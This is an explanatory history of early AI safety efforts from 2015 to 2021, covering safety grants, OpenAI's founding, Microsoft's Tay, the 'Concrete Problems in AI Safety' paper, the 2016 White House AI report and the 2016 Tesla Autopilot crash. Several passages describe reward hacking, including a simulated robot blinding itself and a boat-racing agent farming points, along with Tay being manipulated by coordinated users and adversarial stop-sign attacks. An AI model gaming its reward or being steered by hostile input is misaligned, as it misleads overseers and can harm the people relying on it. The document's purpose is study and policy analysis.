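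The largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy under Bostrom. It was worth $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Most of the others were small, averaging roughly $160,000 for up to three years' work. Heather Roff studied human control of weapons. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, worked on learning systems that detect when they encounter something their designers did not anticipate. Three projects looked at how a machine might learn what people want by observing them.

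Open Philanthropy's own account, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), is unusually frank about the program's weaknesses. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, which held budgets down and may have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Open Philanthropy also thought that some projects would have found money elsewhere and that the research might prove useless. It contributed anyway because it wanted academics to see that they could get funding to study AI safety. Changing that perception seems to have been the grants' main achievement. The institute ran a second, smaller round in 2018, with about $2 million for ten projects.

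### OpenAI

On 11 December 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. In the founding post, OpenAI (2015) said that its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 ImageNet paper, became research director. The founders wrote that human-level AI might do enormous good or damage, and that when it came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

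OpenAI's remedy was mainly to spread the technology widely. It promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Wide distribution addresses the fear that one company will control AI, which was Musk's complaint about Google, but it does not help with Bostrom's control problem and may make deliberate misuse easier. The original post allowed for these risks only with the word "safely". In the copy that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

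OpenAI hired safety researchers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. It never received the full $1 billion, and wrote in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In 2019 its leaders created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and took $1 billion from Microsoft. They had also begun to retreat from openness, and that year they held back the full version of a language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse.

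### Tay

Microsoft's Tay was the best-known AI failure of the period. The company released the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to chat with Americans aged 18 to 24 and learn from what they wrote. Some users quickly found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and others sent it abusive messages. Within about 16 hours it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it down.

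Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days later. He said the team had tested Tay with many kinds of user and prepared for several kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the kind that a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack. The team also had some reason for confidence, since a similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China. Tay was a failure of both safety and security, because a system that behaved well with one group of users was released to another, some of whom were trying to break it.

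Microsoft put Tay back online by mistake a week later and had to remove it again. At the end of the year, the company released a successor, Zo, that avoided politics and religion. Tay physically injured nobody, and most people took the affair as an embarrassment for Microsoft. It looks more instructive now because, of all the events of 2011 to 2016, it comes closest to the problem that makers of public chatbots have faced since 2022, when millions of strangers began looking for inputs that the testers had missed.

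### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Three months after Tay, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper that did most to make AI safety an ordinary topic in computer science. It covers only accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and leaves out privacy, security and military use. It illustrates the subject with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that, like AlphaGo, learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

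| Problem | What has gone wrong in the design | What the cleaning robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The reward leaves out things that people care about | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Reward hacking | The robot can earn the reward without doing the job | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Judging the work properly costs too much to do often | Throw out a mobile phone with the sweet wrappers |
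| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training environment | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office, or wash a pet with soap |

The obvious fixes tend to fail. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in the room that it could break. She could penalise any change from the way the room looked at the start, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing it too. She could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

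A more mathematical idea is to penalise the robot's influence, measured as the amount of information its choice of actions can carry into the future state of the world. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for just one bit, because it is either pressed or not. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

Reward hacking happens because designers reward what they can measure. If a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, its designers might reward it for using bleach, and it could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Capping the reward would not stop a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI published a real case in December 2016. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game, rewarding it for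 the game's score, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed that a cleaning robot see its true reward in only a small share of cases and learn to predict it in the rest. The robot might learn, for example, that the amount of visible dirt is an easy way to estimate what a careful inspector would think. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind tried a version of this. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, a second model learned to predict those choices, and the robot was trained to do what that model predicted the person would prefer. About 900 choices were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of the method to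 train ChatGPT, which makes this the paper's most consequential line of research. The method is also open to reward hacking, since a system can learn to please the person judging it without doing the task well.

The standard statistical correction for distributional shift is to reweight the training data. Let *x* be what the robot sees and *y* the right answer, with distribution *p₀* in the training data and *p\** in the place where the robot now works. If only the mix of inputs has changed, so that *p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x)*, engineers can give each training example the weight *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*. An input twice as common in the office as in the factory then counts double. The method breaks down when the two places are very different, because a few rare examples get enormous weights. Nobody can check that only the mix of inputs has changed without knowing the right answers in the new place. The paper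 therefore set a more modest goal of building a system that usually performs well and can tell when it is performing badly. One of its examples of failing to meet this goal was a language model that produces offensive text with full confidence that the text is fine.

Several of the ideas in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were not new. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had already been studying how a machine might tamper with its own reward, and the paper credited the institute, though it called that work more philosophical. "Concrete Problems" came from researchers at leading laboratories, tied each problem to methods that their colleagues already used, and suggested experiments that a student could start at once. It said that extreme scenarios were unnecessary to the argument and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". A researcher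 could therefore work on reward hacking without holding any opinion about superintelligence. The paper also answered the objection that bad objectives were just bad engineering. It argued that the same few causes, such as rewards based on imperfect sensors, kept producing failures in unrelated systems and so deserved study in their own right.

Other researchers soon built on the 2016 paper's list of problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, turned several of them into small test games. In one game, the program earns a reward for reaching a goal, but a hidden score deducts 10 points if it pushes a box into a corner, where it can't get the box out again. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 paper a landmark. Nobody has measured how many people the paper persuaded, and the money and jobs that arrived in the same years must also have helped persuade them.

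### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. They promised to develop and share best practices, improve public understanding, and provide a forum where companies and outsiders could discuss AI's effects on society. Safety was one of several topics, along with fairness, transparency and privacy. Eric Horvitz and Suleyman were its first co-chairs. The companies agreed to fund it and give outsiders equal seats on its board, but they did not commit to following its recommendations. They also said it would not lobby governments.

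The Partnership on AI had no executive director until late 2017. It then grew to around a hundred member organisations and produced some useful work, including a public database of AI incidents in 2020. It had no power over its funders, so it was always likely to be criticised for failing to influence them. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 because it had seen no sign that the partnership was changing how its corporate members behaved.

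By the end of 2016 the case rated "commitment" on the four-level scale, because of the grants and because OpenAI and DeepMind employed safety researchers. The Singularity Institute would have earned the same rating a decade earlier, so the rating does not reflect the main change, which was that companies building advanced AI had started to pay for safety work themselves.

### What the experts disagreed about

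Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent AI researchers who took the risk seriously, beginning with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It was a response to sceptics, who often dismissed the worry as something for physicists and billionaires. The list does not show how common such researchers were.

In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published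 the results in September under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, which didn't show whether experts thought it dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him as unworried. The same figures would have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close. He had also helped run a survey that did ask about outcomes, and more than half of the highly cited researchers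 who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about what the survey meant. A person can expect a danger in 40 years and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. But their figure is shaky, because only 29 of the 100 researchers in that group had replied. Etzioni conceded little on the substance in his November response, but he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

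AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a larger survey of machine-learning researchers, provided better evidence. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and about half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Etzioni's 25-year period does not end until 2041, but the shorter range that six fellows chose looks much more plausible now than it did in 2016.

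Critics also objected that talk of distant risk drew attention from harm that AI was already doing or would soon do. Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni told GeekWire that the "evil AI" of films was far from existing technology and distracted people from real concerns. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research argued in the New York Times in June 2016 that biased software in policing and hiring was already hurting people, and that the wealthy white men who worried most about superintelligence were those whom such software was least likely to hurt.

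Defenders replied that preparation takes a long time and that much of the research addresses both present and long-term risks. A method that tells a robot when it is in an unfamiliar situation would also help a medical program that meets an unfamiliar kind of patient. Amodei and colleagues chose their problems partly for this reason. The reply works well for accidents but poorly for Crawford's examples, where the software may do exactly what its buyer wants and the dispute is over who bears the harm. There is little sign that the long-term work took money from other work, since the 2015 grants came to $7 million over three years and some of them funded studies of weapons and jobs. It is harder to rule out that it drew attention away, since newspapers in 2015 gave more space to Hawking and Musk than to biased software.

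### From Asilomar to Anthropic

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. Attendees voted on a list of draft principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Some principles dealt with issues in existing systems, such as transparency after an accident. Others would have been out of place in the 2009 panel's report, including strict controls on AI that improves itself and a call for rival teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles were not binding, but more than a thousand AI researchers signed them, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

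The companies meanwhile added ethics teams and boards. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that DeepMind launched a unit in October 2017 to study AI's effects on society. Google published AI principles in 2018. In March 2019 it announced an outside council of eight people, which was due to meet four times that year but never did. Google hoped the council would help it avoid another backlash like the one over its work for the Pentagon, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Employees objected to one member's views on gay and transgender rights, another member resigned, and Google cancelled the council after little more than a week, Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

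Google's internal team lasted longer, but Timnit Gebru, who jointly led it, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. In May 2021 Google announced plans to double its AI ethics staff, but this did not settle whether they could publish findings that the company disliked.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI around the same time. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Chris Olah, his co-author on *Concrete Problems*, founded Anthropic to build large AI models and do safety research on them. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, about 17 times the total of the 2015 grants. Most of that would go on computing power, and Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. Anthropic also became a rival to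 OpenAI, which Musk and Altman had started partly because they distrusted Google with AGI. Concern about safety had now twice added a competitor to the race that the Asilomar signatories wanted to slow.

At the end of 2021 the case still rated as "commitment". The laboratories were spending far more on safety than in 2016, but no law required them to, and they could close a team or a board whenever they chose.

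## The White House inquiry of 2016

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's win in Seoul, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, announced a series of workshops and a new working group on the benefits and risks of AI. The laboratories were setting up their first safety teams at the time. The resulting OSTP report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October. It was the fullest government study of AI in the early period. It directly addressed the fear of superintelligence and concluded that this fear should have little effect on policy.

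### Five workshops and 161 responses

The working group was a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council. Twenty departments and agencies had seats on it, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it. Its members were supposed to coordinate research and watch for "important technology milestones" in AI, whether in government, in industry or abroad.

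Between 24 May and 7 July, OSTP and its partners held five public workshops, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. The workshop on safety and control was on 28 June at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) lists speakers from Google, Microsoft, Uber, the National Security Council and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The organiser, William Scherlis, saw a "window of opportunity" to build safety into AI engineering while its methods were still forming. He had in mind problems such as a car that must hand control back to its driver in a construction zone on a rainy night, or two separately built systems that meet while both are still learning.

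Companies also had a commercial motive to care about safety, whether or not they thought about superintelligence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) said that many technical leaders now saw doubts about safety as the main limit on using AI. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows that Dario Amodei spoke at a technical meeting the day before, as did Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute.

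OSTP also asked the public for comments through its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gave people less than four weeks to respond and limited responses to 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced that OSTP had received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. The number of respondents was smaller, because one man sent three responses and Google's former research arm, X, sent nearly the same text twice.

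OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) collects responses of uneven quality. A truck driver wanted AI research stopped because he expected to lose his job to it. Another respondent's only advice was "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, credited Asimov with a famous line by Arthur C. Clarke. The collection is poor evidence of public opinion but a good record of what informed people were asking the government to do.

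### What the respondents wanted

OpenAI sent the most specific warning about security. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues described "adversarial examples", inputs altered slightly to fool a machine-learning system. An attacker might change a stop sign in a way no person would notice but that would make a car read it as a yield sign. The attacker would not need access to the car's software, because an alteration that fools one model often fools others. He could train his own model, find an alteration that works on it, and use that against the car. Goodfellow and his colleagues suggested to OSTP that the government find out where it already relied on machine learning and test military self-driving vehicles against doctored signs. Goodfellow also complained that machine-learning funders considered the problem security research, while security specialists considered it machine learning.

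Boeing's Manuel Beltran argued that systems that learn are "effectively untestable", because a tester can find out roughly what such a system will do but can never prove that it will not do something wrong. He proposed running large numbers of randomised tests to estimate how likely each kind of behaviour is, then licensing the system much as human drivers are licensed. Each system would also contain a small, fixed program, simple enough to test thoroughly, that the rest of the system could not override. Such a program is a sensible safeguard for a drone that strays off course, since it can check the drone's position against a map. The approach is much harder to apply where recognising the danger takes as much intelligence as doing the job.

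Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan wanted the most regulation. He imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI is told only to maximise profit. The system calculates that profits are 0.6% higher under one party's presidents, and quietly changes what users in swing states see. Toyama proposed licences and government oversight for the riskiest systems, and logs like those kept by an aircraft's flight recorder. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He suggested that inspectors could find hidden systems by their use of energy, computer chips and network capacity.

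The council reported a general consensus among respondents against broad regulation of AI research or practice. Even those most worried about superintelligence agreed. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford called regulation because of superintelligence "extremely premature and undesirable". It asked instead for research funding, for example to study how to keep a learning system from resisting human interruption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also advised against broad regulation, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, its own selection of the responses.

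The Future of Life Institute asked for at least 5% of AI funding to go to making systems safe, robust and understandable. The federal government spent about $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016, so 5% of that alone would have been about $60 million a year, far more than the institute's grants in 2015.

Respondents disagreed more about how seriously to take the long-term danger. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of "rogue AI" rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that researchers were actually worried about machines that pursue their programmed goals "all too well", when those goals are not quite what the designers intended. AAAI reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it called research on safer methods "urgently needed". It suggested that the government consider limiting the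 speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as financial trading, so that people could keep up with them.

### Safety, security and fairness

On safety, the council mainly argued that developers should not deploy a system unless they can justify their confidence that it is safe and controllable. It quoted the cleaning-robot examples from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at length to show how hard it is to leave the "closed world" of the laboratory. It thought that the underlying problem was how to give machines common sense, and that researchers were making slow progress on it.

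Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the Pittsburgh workshop that extensive testing was the best protection available, because nobody could see clearly how the models worked. He said developers should list all the bad outcomes they can think of and write specialised tests for each. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. Its developers had found it accurate on a high percentage of photographs in tests. To catch the error, they would have needed a separate test of human faces, with people checking the captions. Moore's method is useful, but it depends on somebody thinking of the failure first, as Microsoft's experience with Tay had shown that spring.

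The council's long-term goal was "a mature field of AI safety engineering". Roman Yampolskiy had proposed much the same name in 2011, but he had also proposed a ban on AGI research, which the council did not. It said that engineering fields usually begin with talented amateurs working from intuition, followed by skilled tradespeople who build and sell products using rules of thumb, and eventually by trained professionals who work from established theory. Machine learning was still "as much art as science". The council hoped that AI developers would learn from the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants, who have to make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But bridge engineers can use theory to predict how much weight a beam will bear, and nobody had a comparable theory for neural networks.

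The council was mostly optimistic about cybersecurity. On 4 August 2016, DARPA had held the final of a contest between programs that found and repaired software flaws without human help, and had published all their code. The council expected such tools to make good security much cheaper. It noted that AI would also have offensive uses but did not discuss the fact that a program that finds flaws is just as useful to an attacker. It recommended that agencies' AI and security staff consult each other so that AI systems would be "resilient to intelligent adversaries", which was harder to act on than OpenAI's advice about stop signs.

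The council saw fairness as technically similar to safety because developers try to prevent unintended behaviour in both cases. Its main example was a commercial program that some American judges used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

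Both could be right, as an invented example shows. A program labels each person in two groups of 100 as "high risk" or "low risk". In each group, 80% of the people labeled "high risk" reoffend, and 20% of those labeled "low risk" do.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| High risk and do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Low risk and reoffend | 10 | 16 |
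| Low risk and do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is more than three times as likely to get the bad label. This happens because more people in group A reoffend (50 compared with 32), and no imperfect program can satisfy both standards when the rates differ. The council recommended that federal agencies take extra care to check that such systems are effective and fair. Testing can measure both kinds of fairness, but judges and legislators have to choose between them.

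### The "same policies" argument

The council accurately described the fear of an intelligence explosion, including the possibility of human extinction. It argued that officials did not need to decide whether the fear was justified, because the right policies for the "near-to-medium term" were "almost exactly the same" either way. It recommended that the government deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and pay for some research on longer-term ones. It said long-term fears deserved some attention but "should not be the main driver of public policy".

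The logic is sound if one accepts the premise. Let *p* be the probability that the fear is justified. A policy's expected value is *p* times its value if the fear is justified, plus (1 − *p*) times its value if the fear is unjustified. A policy that is best in both cases is therefore best for every value of *p*, so there is no point in arguing about *p*.

The premise could hold only if general AI was far away, the government would see it coming, and work on existing systems would help with later ones. The third condition was plausible, since a robot that finds a way to collect its reward without doing the intended task has much the same defect that Bostrom feared in a superintelligence. The responses also gave the premise some support, because the organisations most afraid of superintelligence were mainly asking for research money. MIRI called the council's report "very promising" and its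 recommendations on general AI reasonable.

The premise fails for any policy that is harmful if the fear is unfounded and very valuable if it is justified. Suppose a licensing rule for the most powerful systems would lose society 1 unit of innovation if the fear is unfounded and save 100 units if it is justified. If *p* is the probability that the fear is justified, the rule is worth having when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% should therefore want the rule, while somebody who puts it at one in a thousand should not. These numbers are invented, but several real proposals involved the same kind of trade-off, including Toyama's licences, Hibbard's search for hidden systems and Yampolskiy's review boards. So did the suggestion from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute that governments encourage developers to cooperate rather than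 race each other and neglect safety. None of the council's recommendations took up this suggestion.

The argument also leaves out how much to spend. People who agree that the government should fund safety research might still disagree about whether to spend $5 million or $500 million, and the right amount depends heavily on *p*.

The council's recommendation to steadily increase AI research spending also contradicts the equivalence. The council quoted Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is good if the fear is unfounded, but it leaves less time to solve the control problem if the fear is justified. In effect, the council answered the question it had seemed to avoid, by judging that *p* was low, or at least that the danger was far off.

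President Obama was more open about relying on time. In a Wired interview that MIRI quotes, he said it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general AI "developing on the horizon". If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could work out what to do. This plan is reasonable if the danger develops slowly and somebody monitors it.

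### The forecast and the milestones

In the letter that opens the report, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. That is hard to reconcile with a survey the council cited a few pages later, in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after Holdren and Smith's date.

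The council acknowledged that such forecasts had a poor record. A review of technology forecasts had found that those made more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss, and a study of 95 predictions about AI since 1950 had found that most put general AI about 20 years away, whenever they were made. The council took this as a warning against optimism, but it is just as good a reason to distrust a confident forecast that something will not happen in 20 years.

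The forecast has ten years left, but it already looks overconfident. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that the DeepMind co-founder thought a basic form of AGI would more likely than not arrive within about a year. Legg has a professional interest in the subject, and his "minimal" version may be easier to reach than the council's definition. Even so, very few people working on AI would now call general AI by 2036 "very unlikely".

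The milestones have held up much better. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops how the government could tell that general AI was getting close, and they gave three kinds of answer.

| Sign of progress | Example given in 2016 | Position at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system does broader, less structured tasks | A robot that cleans a house as well as a person | Software agents do long and varied work on computers; household robots have advanced much more slowly |
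| One method replaces several | A single method for problems that used to need different ones | The same kind of large neural network handles text, images, speech and code |
| A specific technical problem falls, above all transfer learning | A model that learns English-to-Spanish translation and then quickly picks up Chinese-to-French, or writing poetry in Russian | Chatbots do all of these on request |

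Transfer learning means using what a system has learned from one task to learn another faster. GPT-3 did something close to this in 2020, when it could translate or write verse after seeing a few examples in a user's request, with no further training. This doesn't exactly match the council's example, because a large language model has already read a great deal of French and Russian and doesn't start from Spanish alone. But an official who had this list would have had good reason to take notice then, two years before ChatGPT.

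The researchers had offered their answers as different views of how to reach general AI, but training very large networks on very large datasets produced most of the progress on all three. The housecleaning robot was the least useful example, because anyone waiting for it would have missed the progress in software.

### After January 2017

Three of the council's 23 recommendations concerned monitoring AI. The council asked the subcommittee to monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials and update the list of milestones (Recommendation 10). It asked the government to monitor AI in other countries (Recommendation 11). It also asked companies to tell the government how they were progressing and whether they expected to reach a milestone soon (Recommendation 12).

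The Obama administration published the 23 recommendations with 100 days left in office. Only one set a deadline, for a study of automation and jobs, and the White House met it that December. None came with funding. The case therefore rated "inquiry" on the four-level scale at the end of 2016.

A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, lasted longer. It set out seven strategies for federally funded research, the fourth of which was to make AI systems safe and secure. That strategy included work on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and on ways to monitor and confine them. This put superintelligence on the government's research agenda, though the plan set aside no money for it.

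President Trump left the post of OSTP director vacant for almost two years. In May 2018 his administration created a Select Committee on AI, made up of senior research officials, and that September the committee asked the public how to update the 2016 plan. The programme that coordinates federal computing research still listed the 2016 subcommittee among the bodies involved (NITRD, 2018), so the subcommittee still existed, at least formally. The update appeared in June 2019. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), it kept most of the original plan and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry.

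By 2019, the emphasis had shifted to competition. In February, Trump signed an executive order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", that directed agencies to prioritize AI research and give researchers more data and computing power. It addressed safety mainly through technical standards and public trust. In November 2020, his administration instructed regulators to avoid measures that would needlessly hold back AI. The change was more in tone than in substance, since the council had also wanted to keep regulation light.

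The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate AI policy and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also provided for an advisory committee whose subjects included progress towards AGI, which was the closest equivalent in law to recommendation 10. The government did not appoint the committee's members until April 2022.

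Recommendation 10 seems to have lapsed. The subcommittee may have briefed officials in private, but there is no public sign that it updated the milestones, even after GPT-3. Recommendation 11 did better, because rivalry with China gave officials a strong reason to watch foreign progress. Recommendation 12 depended entirely on companies' goodwill, because they had no duty to report their most powerful models until President Biden imposed one by executive order in October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

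The council had correctly warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories more secretive. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The "same policies" argument depended on the government noticing when general AI was no longer distant, but later administrations neglected monitoring, which was meant to ensure this, more than any other part of the council's plan.

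At the end of 2021 the case narrowly rated "binding rule", because in December 2020 Trump had signed an order requiring civilian agencies to list their uses of AI and to fix or retire any that did not meet a set of principles, including that AI should be safe and secure. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the order bound only the government's own staff, so an American laboratory could still train the world's most powerful model without telling the federal government.

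## Driverless cars: the first deaths and the first reporting rules

Road transport was the one civilian field in which a safety regulator had to deal with AI early. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars in the United States and can order recalls. In May 2016, a man in Florida died in a car that was steering itself. NHTSA published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* later that year, three weeks before the White House report on AI. The policy set out what companies should do before putting self-driving cars on public roads, but made none of it compulsory.

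### The policy of September 2016

NHTSA adopted a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road at all times. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no human help but works only in certain places and conditions, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. Most of the guidance was for Levels 3 to 5.

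American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government does not approve a model before it goes on sale. No federal standard covered driving software. A company could therefore legally sell a self-driving car that had a conventional design and met the existing standards, though NHTSA could order a recall if the car proved dangerous.

NHTSA asked each company to send it a "safety assessment" letter covering 15 areas. Four dealt with driving: where and when the system should work, how it detects and responds to objects, how it reaches a safe state after a failure, and how the company tested all this. The other 11 were data recording, privacy, system safety, cybersecurity, controls and displays, crashworthiness, consumer education, registration, behaviour after a crash, compliance with the law, and ethics. The White House (2016) said that carmakers would sign the assessment to "certify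 that their vehicles are ready for public roads". But the form let a company tick "does not meet this guidance area" and still proceed.

The policy included a model for state governments, which would keep control of licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability. A company that wanted to test cars would apply to a lead agency in the state, name its test drivers and show that it could pay at least $5 million in damages. The state could bar the cars from places such as school zones. The federal government set no standard for how well the software drove, but NHTSA "strongly" encouraged states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the federal government, and said it did not intend for them to write the guidance into law.

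### Williston, Florida, May 2016

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how, on 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The Tesla went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver, whom EHS Today (2017) names as Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

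Autopilot never detected the truck and held its speed until the impact. The car's separate emergency braking system, which acted only when its camera and radar agreed, gave no warning and did not brake. NHTSA (2017) explained that the camera software recognised vehicles by comparing them with a large set of pictures of vehicles from behind, and that the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The side of a trailer crossing the road did not fit either description. The weakness resembles the "distributional shift" described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, except that the industry knew about it. None of the dozen carmakers that NHTSA surveyed had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic.

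Brown was supposed to watch the road with his hands on the wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip and detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times, and six of those times it went on to sound a chime, but he could reset the sequence just by touching the wheel. He would have had at least seven seconds to see the truck.

The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The highway Brown was on had none, but the software let him use the function there. In a concurring statement, board member Christopher Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to think they don't need to pay attention.

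The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to relying too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for so long. It recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were designed for, and find a better way to check drivers' attention than detecting a hand on the wheel. It asked NHTSA to require companies to report crashes and the number of miles driven with the systems on.

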